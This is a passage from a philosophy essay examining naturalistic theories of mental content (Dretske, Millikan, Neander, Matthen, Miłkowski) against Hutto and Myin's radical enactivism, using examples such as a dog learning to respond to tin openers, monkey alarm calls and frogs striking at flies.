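Dretske adds learning. Suppose Ava's dog has a brain state that occurs when someone opens a tin. At first the state has little effect on what the dog does. But whenever the dog happens to run to the kitchen while someone is opening a tin, it gets fed, and after a while the state itself makes the dog run there. Another state occurs when the fridge hums, but it doesn't come to control the dog's running, because running to the kitchen when the fridge hums brings no food. The first state came to control the running because it correlated with the opening of tins. On Dretske's view, it thereby acquired the function of indicating that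 someone is opening a tin. If a tin opener whirrs on television, the state occurs and the dog runs, but there is no tin. The state has failed to perform its function, and Dretske says that it has misrepresented the situation.

In the discussion under Piccinini's post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner complained that he couldn't find an argument against Dretske's account in Hutto and Myin's book. Dretske never thought that content was mere covariance, and the learning he adds doesn't need content to work on, because the dog's brain only has to be sensitive to which things occur together. Buckner sees only "a little elementary learning theory" here, which he thinks shouldn't worry a naturalist.

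Buckner also argued that content defined in this way supports counterfactuals. This brain state, and not the one that goes with the fridge, came to control the dog's running because it covaried with the opening of tins. If it hadn't, learning wouldn't have recruited it.

Hutto replied that we have to be careful not to presuppose content. Dretske wrote that what a state indicates or means is the information it carries. If that information is only covariance, then indicating and meaning in this sense involve no more content than smoke's covariance with fire does. Hutto couldn't see how contentless covariance and contentless indication could produce content when learning selects a state for carrying them. Taken alone, this is a poor argument, because a combination can have a property that its parts lack, as when flour and eggs make a cake. Hutto would have to show that this particular combination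 doesn't produce content. He conceded that he and Myin might need to say more about Dretske, and that if Dretske's theory worked, they would be wrong about cognition and not merely about a word.

Hutto had a better argument in a 1999 book, which he quoted at length to Buckner. It concerns Dretske's distinction between analog and digital information. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that there is coffee in the cup, but also the cup's colour and how full it is. The sentence "There is coffee in the cup" leaves out those details. The photograph carries the information about the coffee in analog form, because it also carries more specific information, and the sentence carries it in digital form. Dretske thought that the senses deliver far more information than an animal can use, and that the animal classifies things by losing most of that information. Hutto's example, from the philosopher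 Kathleen Akins, is a hunting bat. Some neurons in its auditory cortex fire only when two sounds arrive with a certain delay between them and a certain difference in frequency, and everything else about the sounds is lost.

Hutto objects that even digital information is nested. Every square is a rectangle, so a state that indicates a square also indicates a rectangle. Likewise, if the dog's state indicates that someone is opening a tin, it also indicates that someone is opening a container. Hutto asks why we should say that learning gave the state the function of indicating one and not the other.

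Buckner answered that Dretske counts only the most specific information, the information that doesn't follow from anything else the state carries. This works for squares and tins, but not for two properties that necessarily occur together, such as being a rabbit and being a set of undetached rabbit parts. Dretske accepted that a simple concept couldn't distinguish such properties, and Buckner knew of no case in which a psychologist had needed it to. That seems reasonable, since people who study dogs aren't trying to find out whether dogs think of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts.

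The television is a worse problem for Dretske. The dog's state occurs whenever there is the right kind of whirr, whatever its source. If the same programme had been on while the dog was learning, the state would have occurred then too. So perhaps the state only indicated the whirr, in which case it didn't misrepresent the television. The counterfactuals that Buckner relies on seem to support this answer. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, concluded that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, judged that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that aspects of the failure point to a better theory.

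Dretske's defenders can say that a whirr without a tin would have brought the dog no food, so learning gave the state control because of the tins. This is true, but it changes what explains the content from what makes the state occur to what had to be there for the dog's response to succeed. Millikan bases her theory on the latter.

### Millikan and the monkeys' alarm calls

Some monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, uses these calls to explain Millikan's theory. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. On this theory, the consumers' behaviour determines what a call means. Looking up helps a monkey survive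 if there is an eagle overhead, so the eagle alarm is true if there is an eagle and false if there isn't.

One attraction of explaining a signal's content by how its receivers use it is that it allows a signal to be false most of the time. A nervous young monkey may give eagle alarms at storks and falling leaves, so that its alarms hardly covary with eagles. They still mean that there is an eagle, because other monkeys still look up when they hear them. Dretske has trouble allowing for this because he starts with what a state reliably indicates.

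Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, argue that Hutto and Myin's objection does not apply to Millikan's theory. They allow that it may apply to the theories of Dretske and Karen Neander, which add a function to a natural correlation. Smoke, for example, correlates with fire whether or not anyone has a use for it. Millikan doesn't start with such a correlation. A honeybee's dance has the function of sending other bees to food, and the dancer and her audience evolved together to make this work. Their evolution settles which place a given dance is supposed to correspond to, and Mann and Pain call this correspondence a mapping relation. The dance's truth condition is that there is food at that place.

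Mann and Pain also apply the theory to parts of a single animal. In a frog, the visual system is the producer and the reflex that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. If the visual system misfires when a fly happens to be in the right place, the signal is accidentally correct and the frog eats. They think any theory of content should allow for such accidents. This is a good test because it distinguishes whether a signal is correct from whether the system that produced it worked properly.

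### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

In the frog, however, it is hard to say what the signal means, since the flies that its ancestors ate were also food, and small, dark and moving. Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle the question. If frogs survived because they ate flies, and the flies were the small dark moving things around the pond, then frogs also survived because they ate small dark moving things. Explanations by natural selection are extensional, which means that they stay true when we swap one description for another description of the same things. We can't make this swap when we describe content, because a state that means "there is a fly" differs from one that means "there is a small dark moving thing", even if every such thing in the pond happens to be a fly.

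Hutto and Myin use Fodor's argument against teleosemantics. What the frog's state means determines when the frog is wrong. When the experimenter's metal pellet rolls past, the state is true if it means "small dark moving thing" and false if it means "food". When a small edible beetle passes, the state is true if it means "food" and false if it means "fly". A theory that doesn't determine which of these meanings the state has can't specify when the frog misrepresents anything.

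Goode and Griffiths, whose 1995 paper Hutto and Myin discuss, thought we needn't choose between descriptions of what the frog's state means. The descriptions answer different questions about the frog, so the state could mean small, dark, moving, nutritious and a fly all at once. This view at least implies that the frog misrepresents the pellet, which isn't nutritious. Hutto and Myin reply that being able to assign a content in some principled way doesn't show that the frog's behaviour requires it to have one.

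Other naturalists have chosen among the possible contents. In a 2017 book, Neander bases content on the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain causes, and it can respond to an object's size, darkness and movement but not to its food value. So for Neander the state means roughly "small dark moving thing", and the frog makes no perceptual mistake about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food. The frog would misrepresent something if a fault in its eye produced the same state when nothing was moving. Millikan bases content on the systems that use the state. The tongue and the gut need food, so for her the state means roughly that there is food. In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea argues that a state's content depends on whichever correlation or structural correspondence explains how the system carries out its task, which may come from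 natural selection, from learning or from what keeps the organism alive. The content of the frog's state would then depend on which correlation best explains how frogs get fed.

Good theories give different answers, which is awkward for naturalists. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve this problem and treats it as a leading reason people suspect the whole naturalist project might fail.

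Mann and Pain offer an apparent solution. They say that Hutto and Myin require that content can be true or false and that it presents its object in a particular way. They think Millikan has to meet only the first requirement. In their example, a man called Fred isn't much affected when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but is upset when the grocer tells him that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died. Like Ava with Hesperus and Phosphorus, Fred doesn't know that his two names refer to one thing, and followers of Frege would again find two contents. Millikan says that Fred's two beliefs have the same content but involve different mental structures, which she calls unicepts. One is connected with the name on the book covers and the other with his neighbour. This difference is enough to explain why only the second report upsets him.

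Mann and Pain are persuasive about Fred, but this doesn't solve the problem of the frog. Twain and Clemens are one man, whereas flies and small dark moving things are different classes, as the pellet shows. The frog's state would therefore have different truth conditions depending on which it was about, and Mann and Pain agree that a theory of content has to settle truth conditions. They say that the signal is true if the moving dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow. Millikan's theory excludes shadows, because they don't feed frogs, but it doesn't obviously exclude beetles. So the theory leaves some indeterminacy between "fly" and "food", though much less than Fodor's argument suggests. Perhaps a naturalist can accept that, since people use the word "fish" perfectly well without having decided whether it applies to lampreys.

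Hutto and Myin think they avoid the indeterminacy problem because, on their view, the frog is directed at a target without describing it. But they also hold that a frog that swallows a pellet has missed its target. If its targets are small dark moving things, it hasn't missed. To count the pellet as a miss, they have to say that the frog is directed at flies or at food, and its evolutionary history settles this no better for directedness than for content. They could borrow Millikan's answer and appeal to what fed the frog's ancestors, but then indeterminacy gives us no reason to prefer their theory to hers.

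### Norms of survival and norms of truth

Hutto and Myin also have an objection that would apply even if the frog's history picked out exactly one thing. A heart is supposed to pump blood, so a heart that stops has failed, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Biological functions supply norms for whether something works, but according to Hutto and Myin, content needs norms of truth or accuracy.

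Teleosemantic theories posit states that are reliably caused by certain things, reliably have certain effects, and were selected by evolution because of both. Such a state has the function of guiding an animal's response to something, but Hutto holds in *Truly Enactive Emotion* that it doesn't yet have the function of saying that "things stand thus and so".

In that paper he criticizes Jesse Prinz's theory of emotions. Prinz thinks sadness represents loss, because evolution set us up to be sad when we lose something. Suppose Ava puts on a mournful record and feels sad, though she hasn't lost anything. On Prinz's theory, her sadness misrepresents her situation. Hutto would say that something other than a loss triggered her sadness, and that it contains no false message. He quotes Godfrey-Smith, who accepts that evolved functions connect organisms to particular things in the world, but notes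 that many such connections have nothing to do with representation. For example, a digestive enzyme evolved to act on one kind of molecule, and nobody thinks the enzyme represents it. *The normativity problem* defends a similar conclusion, that evolved functions can't supply the norms that determinate content requires.

Millikan can explain why the heart and the enzyme have functions but no content. On her theory, a function yields content only where a signal passes between a producer and a consumer that evolved to work together. Blood passes through the heart, but it isn't a signal to anything, so a heart that fails to pump hasn't represented anything falsely. The theory may still attribute content too widely, since hormones pass between organs that evolved together, and it is odd to think of insulin as true or false.

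John Haugeland argued that biology can't supply a norm of truth at all, and Mann and Pain discuss his argument in detail. In his example, insect-eating birds live where most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and they have evolved a mechanism that stops them from attacking anything yellow. An unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, even though most of the striped butterflies are edible. Haugeland says we can't accuse the birds of mistaking the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird avoids the stripes, and a whole species can't be abnormal in the way a single bird can. If the mechanism picks out whatever normally triggers it, it picks out stripes as well as yellow.

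This objection works well against a theory on which a state means whatever normally causes it, but less well against Millikan's. The birds' avoidance is useful when a butterfly is poisonous, so on her theory the signal means something like "poison", and it is false whenever a bird avoids an edible striped butterfly. The whole species can make this mistake for as long as it exists. Haugeland also thought that to represent things objectively, one must be committed to their behaving consistently, so that one would be troubled if two tests of a butterfly's colour disagreed. In a different reply, Mann and Pain point out that he never showed that such commitments couldn't rest on functions, including functions acquired through learning or culture.

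The monkeys show more clearly that a call can succeed biologically without being true. A monkey that looks up at nothing loses a second or two, whereas one that misses an eagle may die. Selection will therefore favour monkeys that call too readily, and most of their alarms may be false even though every monkey is doing what it evolved to do. Both sides can take this as support. For Hutto and Myin, it shows that the biological norm doesn't require monkeys to call only when there is an eagle. For Millikan, it shows that the calls have a truth condition that doesn't reduce to whether the monkeys are working properly. Each side is partly right, because function can determine a condition that behaves much like a truth condition without making it a rule that anyone should meet it.

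So it matters what else a truth condition would need. Mann and Pain complain that critics of Millikan don't tell us. Hutto and Myin give an answer, borrowed from the philosopher Huw Price. People who use language "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". If Ava shouts that there is an eagle, her friends can ask how she knows, and she can take it back. Monkeys can't question a signal or take one back. This is a real difference between making a claim and giving a signal, but someone who thinks a signal can be accurate in the way a map is won't accept that it has to be a claim first. The answer may not help Hutto and Myin much, since Haugeland thought that social rules fall short of truth-telling just as biological ones do, as Toribio (2008) explains in *Normativity*.

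### What the rest of the system does

Matthen uses the example of a woman called Sally to explain why covariance isn't enough for content. He uses letters for her beliefs, but suppose she believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. If we knew only that each belief covaried with the fact it was about, we would have no reason to expect her to conclude anything, because two states can each covary with something in the world without affecting each other.

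Sally does draw the conclusion, because people's beliefs affect one another in ways that suit what the beliefs are about. Matthen thinks this gives beliefs their content. On his view, content is information carried by states that behave as the logic of that information requires, where "logic" includes inductive and practical rules as well as deduction. The information can be plain covariance, and whatever else content requires comes from how the system is organised.

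He thinks that perception works this way too. Some cells in the visual system respond to circles, others to horizontal lines and others to ovals. A brain area that specialises in faces becomes active when these shapes are arranged as eyes, a mouth and the outline of a head, but not when they are jumbled. The cells' covariance with the shapes doesn't guarantee this response, because the system also has to combine their activity in a way that suits what each cell responds to.

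Matthen's view answers one of Hutto and Myin's complaints, that covariance can't account for implication, by showing where implication could come from. The account isn't circular, because we can say which changes of state would preserve covariance with the world, and then ask whether the system makes those changes, without mentioning content.

The face example supports Matthen less well than the Sally example. Hutto and Myin can say that the face area just covaries with faces, because cells that covary with parts of faces feed into it in the right way. Brooks's robot also combines its distance readings in an appropriate way. Matthen would happily give content to both, but someone who doubts that the robot has content will not change their mind on learning that its parts fit together well. His view is more convincing where one state can combine with many others and lead to different conclusions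 depending on which, as Sally's beliefs do. He also needs something more to explain falsehood, since a state that doesn't currently covary with anything might still have to mean something. He uses biological function for this, so he has to answer Hutto and Myin's objection about norms as much as Millikan does.

Miłkowski thinks that philosophers solved the hard problem of content decades ago. He accuses Hutto and Myin of attacking a view that hardly anyone in the field holds, that covariance constitutes content. He also thinks they ignore other kinds of natural information. One is structural similarity, which O'Brien and Opie rely on. Another is what Miłkowski calls control information, an idea he takes from the cybernetics pioneer Donald MacKay. For MacKay, the meaning of a message depends on how it changes what the receiver is ready to do. A lamp that shows whether the stereo is on has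 only two states, but it can affect many of its owner's choices. A computer screen has an enormous number of states, but without a screen reader it makes no difference to a blind person. So we can't tell how much information something carries without looking at who or what uses it.

Miłkowski doesn't think any of these kinds of information is content. His solution, from Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", is to add the function of indicating. In Miłkowski's example, certain neurons have the function of indicating what is in front of someone. In a person with damaged eyesight, they may become active when nothing is there. They then indicate nothing, since indication can't be false. But they still have the function of indicating, and their content is what they would truly indicate if they performed that function, so falsehood depends on truth.

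Miłkowski adds that indication is already a basic form of predication. He says that to indicate that an object has a property is to ascribe the property to it, so indication itself has satisfaction conditions. This is the weakest step in his argument. When we say that a tree's rings indicate that the tree is eighty years old, our sentence has a subject and a predicate, but it doesn't follow that the rings ascribe an age to the tree. If they don't, the content must come from function, and Hutto and Myin deny that it does. Miłkowski is right that naturalists have long had an answer to the claim that covariance isn't enough, but he doesn't show that this answer has persuaded its critics. He calls it a solution "at least in principle" and mentions several faults in Dretske's version.

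### What the dilemma shows

Matthen, Miłkowski, and Mann and Pain all accept that if information is only covariance, it isn't content. To show more than this, Hutto and Myin's dilemma requires their claim that function supplies the wrong kind of norm, which they haven't established. The problem of determining what the frog's response targets doesn't establish it, because their own account requires a determinate target too. Their appeal to people who bind themselves to standards helps only if content has to be like a claim.

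Hutto and Myin also argue that content fixed by an animal's history can't cause anything now. A frog's tongue shoots out because of what its neurons are doing, and it would do the same if the frog had come into existence a minute ago with no ancestors. They conclude that such content could at most explain why frogs are built as they are, not how they catch flies. Dretske answers that explaining why is worth something. A dog runs to the kitchen because of a state in its brain, but that state controls its running because of what it was correlated with in the past. Hutto and Myin can hardly dismiss such explanations, because their own account also explains the frog's directedness by its history, and a frog without ancestors would lack directedness too.

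Mann and Pain worry that the remaining dispute may be about words. Both sides agree that the frog has a visual system and a tongue reflex that evolved together, that a signal passes between them, and that the frog eats when the signal corresponds to something edible. Millikan calls this correspondence truth, and Hutto and Myin don't. Mann and Pain think the demand for modes of presentation makes the dispute more than verbal. The two sides may also differ over how far an explanation of the frog's signal can extend. On Millikan's view, the frog's signal and Ava's shout differ in degree, so an explanation of the first might eventually extend to the second. Hutto and Myin expect that it won't, because they think something new has to appear in between.

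Philosophers of mind disagree about how well naturalists have done. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a meeting with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who took it as accepted wisdom that the project of Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had failed. They found the blogger's view that it had made important progress naive. More recently, Piccinini argued in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* that work on neural representations has brought an explanation closer. He was answering Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, who had written in 2023 that there hadn't been much progress and wanted naturalists to show that their proposed ingredients suffice for intentionality. Piccinini replied that whatever explains intentionality is bound to be sufficient for it. That is true, as they told him, but one still has to show that the ingredients explain it.

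Miłkowski argues that scientists can keep attributing content to animals even if nobody has a finished theory of content, and that requiring one first misplaces the burden of proof. A neuroscientist can use the notion of representation to explain how rats find chocolate without first explaining what representation is, just as a scientist can report a measurement without first explaining what measurement is.

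Hutto disagrees with this less than one might expect. In his exchange with Piccinini, he denied that representationalists need a naturalistic theory of content. He said they could treat representation as basic and justify it by the success of the science, as Burge does, or treat it as a useful fiction. He and Myin, he said, had introduced the hard problem "to make a conditional point": without a developed theory of content, nobody can rule out radical enactivism in advance. He used the same point to defend his wager. On this reading, the dilemma gives no independent reason to think that the frog, the dog or the monkeys lack content, so Hutto and Myin claim more than it supports when they say in later blog posts that naturalistic theories built from covariance, structure and function "will fall short".

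## Whether success and failure already amount to satisfaction conditions

Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan that biological function determines whether a frog's strike succeeds or fails. They disagree with her about whether this gives the frog content, and the answer partly depends on what they mean by "content", which has changed over time. In the 1990s, Hutto thought that simple animals had content, because their states could be correct or incorrect without being true or false.

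### How the definition changed

In *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998), Hutto tries to explain how concepts develop out of something simpler. In one example, an infant hears his mother and represents her as behind him. He can also represent a glass as in front of him, but not as behind him, because he doesn't yet understand that things still exist when he can't see them. An older child who has the concepts of a glass and of being behind something can combine them freely. Because the infant can't do this, he seems to have content without concepts.

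Hutto argued that if the infant's content already involves truth and reference, it can't help explain how thoughts that are true or false arise. If it involves neither, it may have no correctness conditions, in which case it isn't content by Crane's definition. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had allowed that one very basic kind of content might lack correctness conditions. Hutto disagreed, writing that even the most basic content must have them "on the pain of not being content at all".

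Hutto earlier proposed that some correctness conditions are not truth conditions, and he explained them with a modest version of Millikan's theory. On this account, evolution sets the standard for whether a honeybee's dance is correct, and the bee doesn't need a concept of truth. Hutto's critics now defend nearly the same position against him.

In a later paper, *Philosophy of mind's new lease on life*, Hutto observed that theories of mental representation were becoming less about content in a properly semantic sense, and so were moving closer to Thompson's enactivism. By 2013 he had concluded that these theories explain something other than content. One could instead conclude that content is more modest than philosophers used to think.

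In the preface to their 2013 book, Hutto and Myin allowed that there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction. Hutto explained in the discussion under *Radicalizing Enactivism?* that they had been "pretty liberal in our target" because they wanted to deny that basic minds have even a primitive sort of content that differs from the content of beliefs and desires. This broad notion of content makes their thesis bolder, because they have to deny more kinds of content, but also easier to refute, because a critic has to find only one condition of satisfaction in a basic mind, such as a frog's.

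Hutto and Myin's second book, from 2017, uses a more restrictive notion of content. Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science* quotes a passage in which they call some attitudes "contentful in the restrictive sense of possessing correctness conditions". They mean thoughts that refer to things and can be true or false. Having content in this sense means taking things to be a way they might not be. When Ava judges that the milk has gone off, for example, she could be wrong.

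Taken literally, this is too narrow even for Hutto and Myin. If Ava wants it to rain, she doesn't take it to be raining, but her desire surely has content. In introducing the book, Hutto and Myin say that content-involving cognition has "satisfaction or correctness conditions", which covers desires. But they then explain having such conditions as specifying, claiming or stating how things are, which leaves desires out. Perhaps they mean that a state with content specifies some way for things to be, as Ava's desire specifies rain, whether or not it takes them to be that way. Much then depends on what it is to specify something.

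### The objection in five steps

With the 2013 definition, a critic can argue as follows.

1. Basic cognition is directed at targets.
2. An animal can hit or miss its target.
3. Some condition settles whether it has hit or missed.
4. That condition is a satisfaction condition.
5. Whatever has a satisfaction condition has content.

If all five claims are true, basic cognition has content. The claims come from different people. Hutto and Myin are committed to the first two, since they say a frog that swallows a metal pellet has missed its target.

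Raleigh argues for something like the third. Hutto and Myin use biological function to distinguish a frog's appropriate strikes from its inappropriate ones. Defenders of teleosemantics use function to draw the same distinction, but they describe it as one between strikes on which the frog represents something correctly and strikes on which it doesn't. Raleigh concludes only that Hutto and Myin can't raise problems for teleosemantics that their own theory shares, not that frogs have content.

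Hutto has accepted the fourth claim, at least for emotions. In *A New, Better BET* (BET stands for "basic emotion theory"), Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff (2018) say that some activities without content have conditions of satisfaction. Hutto and Myin allowed the fifth claim in their preface. Matthen reads them this way in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, taking radical enactivism to be the view that cognition can be about the world without having conditions of satisfaction.

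Rowlands (2015) raises different objections in *Hard Problems of Intentionality*. He argues that the idea of ur-intentionality is problematic, and that Hutto and Satne haven't shown how to get from it to intentionality with content. He also doubts that anything can be directed at an object without a mode of presentation. If he is right about that, a frog without content has no target to miss, so the objection from success and failure does not arise.

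Douglas Campbell's 2014 review of Hutto and Myin's first book, in *Analysis*, is about accuracy. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Hutto and Myin accept that the lines look unequal, but say there is "simply no question" of the experience being inaccurate. Campbell asks what "inaccurate" could mean if an experience can present things as they aren't without being inaccurate. His argument doesn't depend on anyone succeeding or failing, because someone can look at the lines without trying to do anything with them.

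Campbell also sets out what he takes to be Hutto and Myin's main argument. Attempts to explain content without mentioning language have failed, so content probably depends on language. Cats and dogs have perceptual experiences but no language, so perceptual experiences probably don't represent anything. Campbell finds this conclusion so implausible that he rejects the claim that led to it. He argues that since experiences plainly do represent things, content doesn't depend on language. A critic convinced by the five steps could reason the same way from the frog. That would be a quick way to refute Hutto and Myin, so it matters whether all five steps are true.

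### Hearts and sperm

A heart that stops has failed to perform its biological function. If every success condition were a satisfaction condition, and satisfaction conditions were enough for content, hearts would have content, which nobody in this dispute believes.

The critic can answer that the objection starts with targets, and a heart isn't directed at anything, not even the blood it pumps. A sperm cell is harder to exclude. Millikan often uses this example, and Hutto repeated it in 1998. The function of a sperm is to reach an ovum, though very few ever do. So a sperm seems to have a target, and its function settles what would count as hitting it. By the five steps, it then has content, which is hard to believe.

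The critic might say that a sperm isn't directed in the relevant sense because it isn't an organism with a life of its own. She then needs an account of directedness that includes frogs and excludes sperm, and that account may be what explains the frog's content. If so, the possibility of failure explains much less than the objection suggests. Hutto and Myin have a similar problem. They attribute basic cognition to bacteria, and it isn't obvious why a bacterium swimming towards sugar is directed at something if a sperm swimming towards an ovum isn't.

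A critic can use "content" broadly without finding it wherever something can fail. Coelho Mollo counts any state with satisfaction conditions as having content, but he denies that the magnetic particles in bacteria have content, although a bacterium can end up in the wrong place. So he must think that a bacterium can miss its target without anything in it having a satisfaction condition, and Hutto and Myin can say the same about the frog.

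### Having a success condition and specifying one

When Ava orders a coffee, her order succeeds if someone brings her one, and we can tell this from the order itself because she used the word "coffee". A sycamore seed spins as it falls, which carries it away from its parent tree, and its fall succeeds if it lands where it can grow. But nothing in the seed specifies that condition. We learn it from what happened to earlier seeds. Hutto and Myin can say that a frog's strike, like the seed's fall, has a success condition that neither the frog nor any state of its brain specifies.

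Searle's use of "conditions of satisfaction" supports this reply. For Searle, the content of a state provides its conditions of satisfaction. If a state's success condition comes entirely from something other than its content, it isn't a condition of satisfaction in his sense. A critic therefore can't apply Searle's phrase to anything that can succeed or fail and infer that it has content. She would first have to show that the state itself contributes to the condition.

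Raleigh discusses an imaginary case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski that supports the distinction. Kimus are animals that live near a hill, and snorfs are predators that roam past it every morning. One kimu is born with a mechanism that makes it fond of red things. Something on the hilltop is red, so the kimu climbs the hill each morning and happens to escape the snorfs. It leaves many descendants, who inherit the mechanism. The climb succeeds if it takes a kimu away from snorfs, since that is why the mechanism spread. But Pietroski thinks the state that sends a kimu uphill obviously isn't about snorfs. Raleigh adds that the snorfs might have died out long ago, so no living kimu has ever met one.

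If Pietroski is right, something can have a success condition that isn't its content. Hutto and Myin need this to be possible, but Raleigh uses Pietroski's kimu example against them. Their theory also appeals to what helped an animal's ancestors, so it implies that kimus are directed at places without snorfs. But a kimu has never encountered a snorf, so saying that it is directed at their absence is hardly more plausible than saying that it represents their absence. Hutto and Myin could appeal to what each kimu has learned, but the kimus in the example haven't learned anything about snorfs.

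Content can also stay the same while success conditions change. Raleigh imagines a drawing of a house that someone uses on Monday to show what a particular house looks like, on Tuesday as a plan for builders, and on Wednesday to ask whether there is a house like this in Bochum. On Monday the drawing is accurate if it matches the house. On Tuesday the builders, rather than the drawing, succeed or fail. On Wednesday there is nothing for the drawing to match and nobody for it to instruct. Yet it represents the same kind of building on all three days. So what counts as success seems to depend not only on what the drawing specifies but also on how someone is using it.

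Animals may still specify something. All sycamore seeds have much the same success condition, but each bee dance has its own, which depends on how the bee dances. Hutto explained this in 1998 by comparing the dance to a photocopier. A photocopier has the general function of copying whatever is on the glass, so when someone puts a letter there, it has the function of copying that letter, even if nobody has copied it before. Similarly, a bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before, which sends the others to a place where none of them has been. Evolution settled how dances correspond to places, but the particular dance determines where the nectar should be.

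The frog's strike is like the dance in this respect. The tongue has to go where the fly is, so activity in the frog's visual system must affect where the tongue goes. If the activity had been different, the fly would have had to be in a different place for the strike to succeed. A critic can therefore say that the activity specifies where the fly must be. If so, Hutto and Myin are wrong to say that the frog's success condition does not depend on the frog's present state, though they may be right about a sperm, whose target is always an ovum.

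Myin would probably answer with "specificity without specification", a phrase he borrowed from van Dijk and applied to the songbird. The activity in the frog's visual system directs the strike to one place rather than another, but it isn't a claim that there is a fly there. This is true, and a critic can accept it if she never thought that specifying a place meant making a claim about it. The street map of Lisbon doesn't make claims either, in the sense in which Ava does when she complains about the milk, but it shows where the tram stops are. Hutto and Myin need a reason to think that nothing in a frog can show where something is, even in the way the map does.

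### Fear and other basic emotions

Emotions are a useful test, because people criticise them without treating them as claims. If a dog is terrified of a vacuum cleaner, we can say its fear is misplaced without supposing that the dog has told itself anything.

Hutto and colleagues defend basic emotion theory, which holds that some emotions are evolved patterns of bodily change, expression and behaviour that people everywhere share. The usual examples come from a 1971 study in which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen showed photographs of faces to people in literate and non-literate cultures. Both groups associated certain expressions with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, surprise and sadness. Hutto and colleagues think basic emotions have no content, while other emotions acquire it through social practices.

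The philosopher Rebekka Hufendiek objects that such an account leaves out the difference between adequate and inadequate fear. Fear is adequate if the situation is really dangerous. If fear is only a racing heart, a rush of adrenaline and a tendency to run, all reliably caused by certain stimuli, there seems to be nothing for it to get right.

Hutto and colleagues agree that there is a norm here, but deny that anything has to represent it. They rely on the philosopher Richard Moran, who describes loving and caring as active responses that answer to standards set by the things we respond to. Moran compares them to the pleasure of idly stroking a surface. Only some surfaces, and some ways of stroking them, give that pleasure, and the person stroking doesn't decide which. Hutto and colleagues conclude that such activities have conditions of satisfaction, which "need not be contentfully represented".

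This commits Hutto to rejecting the principle, which he and Myin allowed in 2013, that there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction. If that principle were true and basic emotions had such conditions, they would have content. Hutto's 2018 wording is also hard to reconcile with what he and Myin had written a few months earlier, when they called having satisfaction or correctness conditions the special feature of content-involving cognition. Presumably Hutto now uses "conditions of satisfaction" for any standard that an activity can meet, and thinks that only some of these standards involve content. That position is reasonable, but it implies that the liberal notion of content targeted in the first book was too broad.

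The comparison with stroking doesn't fit fear very well. If Ava runs her hand over sandpaper, she doesn't get the pleasure she was after, so her stroking fails in the way a desire does when the world doesn't supply what is wanted. The dog's fear of the vacuum cleaner may work perfectly, making its heart race and getting it safely behind the sofa, but the fear is still inadequate because there was no danger. This resembles a false belief more than an unsatisfied desire. Loving and caring are also odd examples of basic emotions, since love wasn't on Ekman and Friesen's list and many theorists have left it off theirs.

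Hutto and colleagues also argue that unconscious representations are just a replacement for explicit judgements, and differ from them only in being hidden. Few philosophers still think that fear requires the judgement that something is dangerous. If we don't need the judgement to explain why fear can be adequate or inadequate, they reason, we don't need the hidden replacement either. This works against someone who thinks that a dog's brain contains an unspoken sentence about vacuum cleaners, but not against Burge or Coelho Mollo, who think that animals represent things in ways quite unlike judgement. Someone could agree that judgements are too sophisticated for a dog and still think that the dog's fear presents the vacuum cleaner as dangerous.

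Hutto can still explain, without appealing to content, why the dog's fear of the machine is misplaced. Fear evolved because it protected animals from danger, and the machine isn't dangerous. He explained Ava's sadness when she plays a mournful record in the same way. But someone who asks why the dog's fear is misplaced usually wants to know what is wrong with being afraid of that machine, and the history of fear in dogs explains this only indirectly.

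### Whether directedness shrinks to response

If nothing in a frog specifies what it is after, it becomes harder to say what its directedness adds to the fact that it responds to flies and that its responses have a certain history. Noë says that Hutto and Myin avoid the problem of intentionality instead of solving it, and that their position amounts to "reductionism and eliminativism". In a passage that Hutto and colleagues quote, O'Brien and Opie similarly say that contentless intentionality is behaviourism under another name, and that "it's been tried before, and it doesn't work". Behaviourists tried to explain what animals do by their history of stimuli and responses, but O'Brien and Opie think that the stimuli an animal receives from moment to moment are too meagre to explain its rich and specific behaviour.

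Matthen traces the worry to Aristotle, who asked in *De Anima* how perceiving something differs from merely being affected by it. Aristotle's opponents treated perception as an effect of the world on the perceiver. Hutto and Myin add that the perceiver also affects the world, but Matthen thinks this doesn't answer Aristotle's question, since two wrestlers also affect each other. He suspects that this doesn't trouble Hutto and Myin much, because they describe ways of experiencing as "ways of responding".

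The wrestling example also bears on success and failure. Matthen asks us to consider wrestling apart from any mental process in the background. Viewed that way, two bodies are pushing against each other, and neither is winning. One wrestler wins by pinning the other only because both are trying to pin each other, or because they are competing under rules that make a pin a win. So interaction alone, however complicated, doesn't provide a success condition. Something has to be added, and for a frog Hutto and Myin add its evolutionary and individual history.

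This history distinguishes a frog from hair warming in the sun, but not from the frog's own stomach, which also has a history and a function and responds to flies. Hutto and Myin say that directedness belongs to the whole organism and shows in what the organism does. That excludes the stomach, but the restriction may seem arbitrary unless whole organisms do something that stomachs can't.

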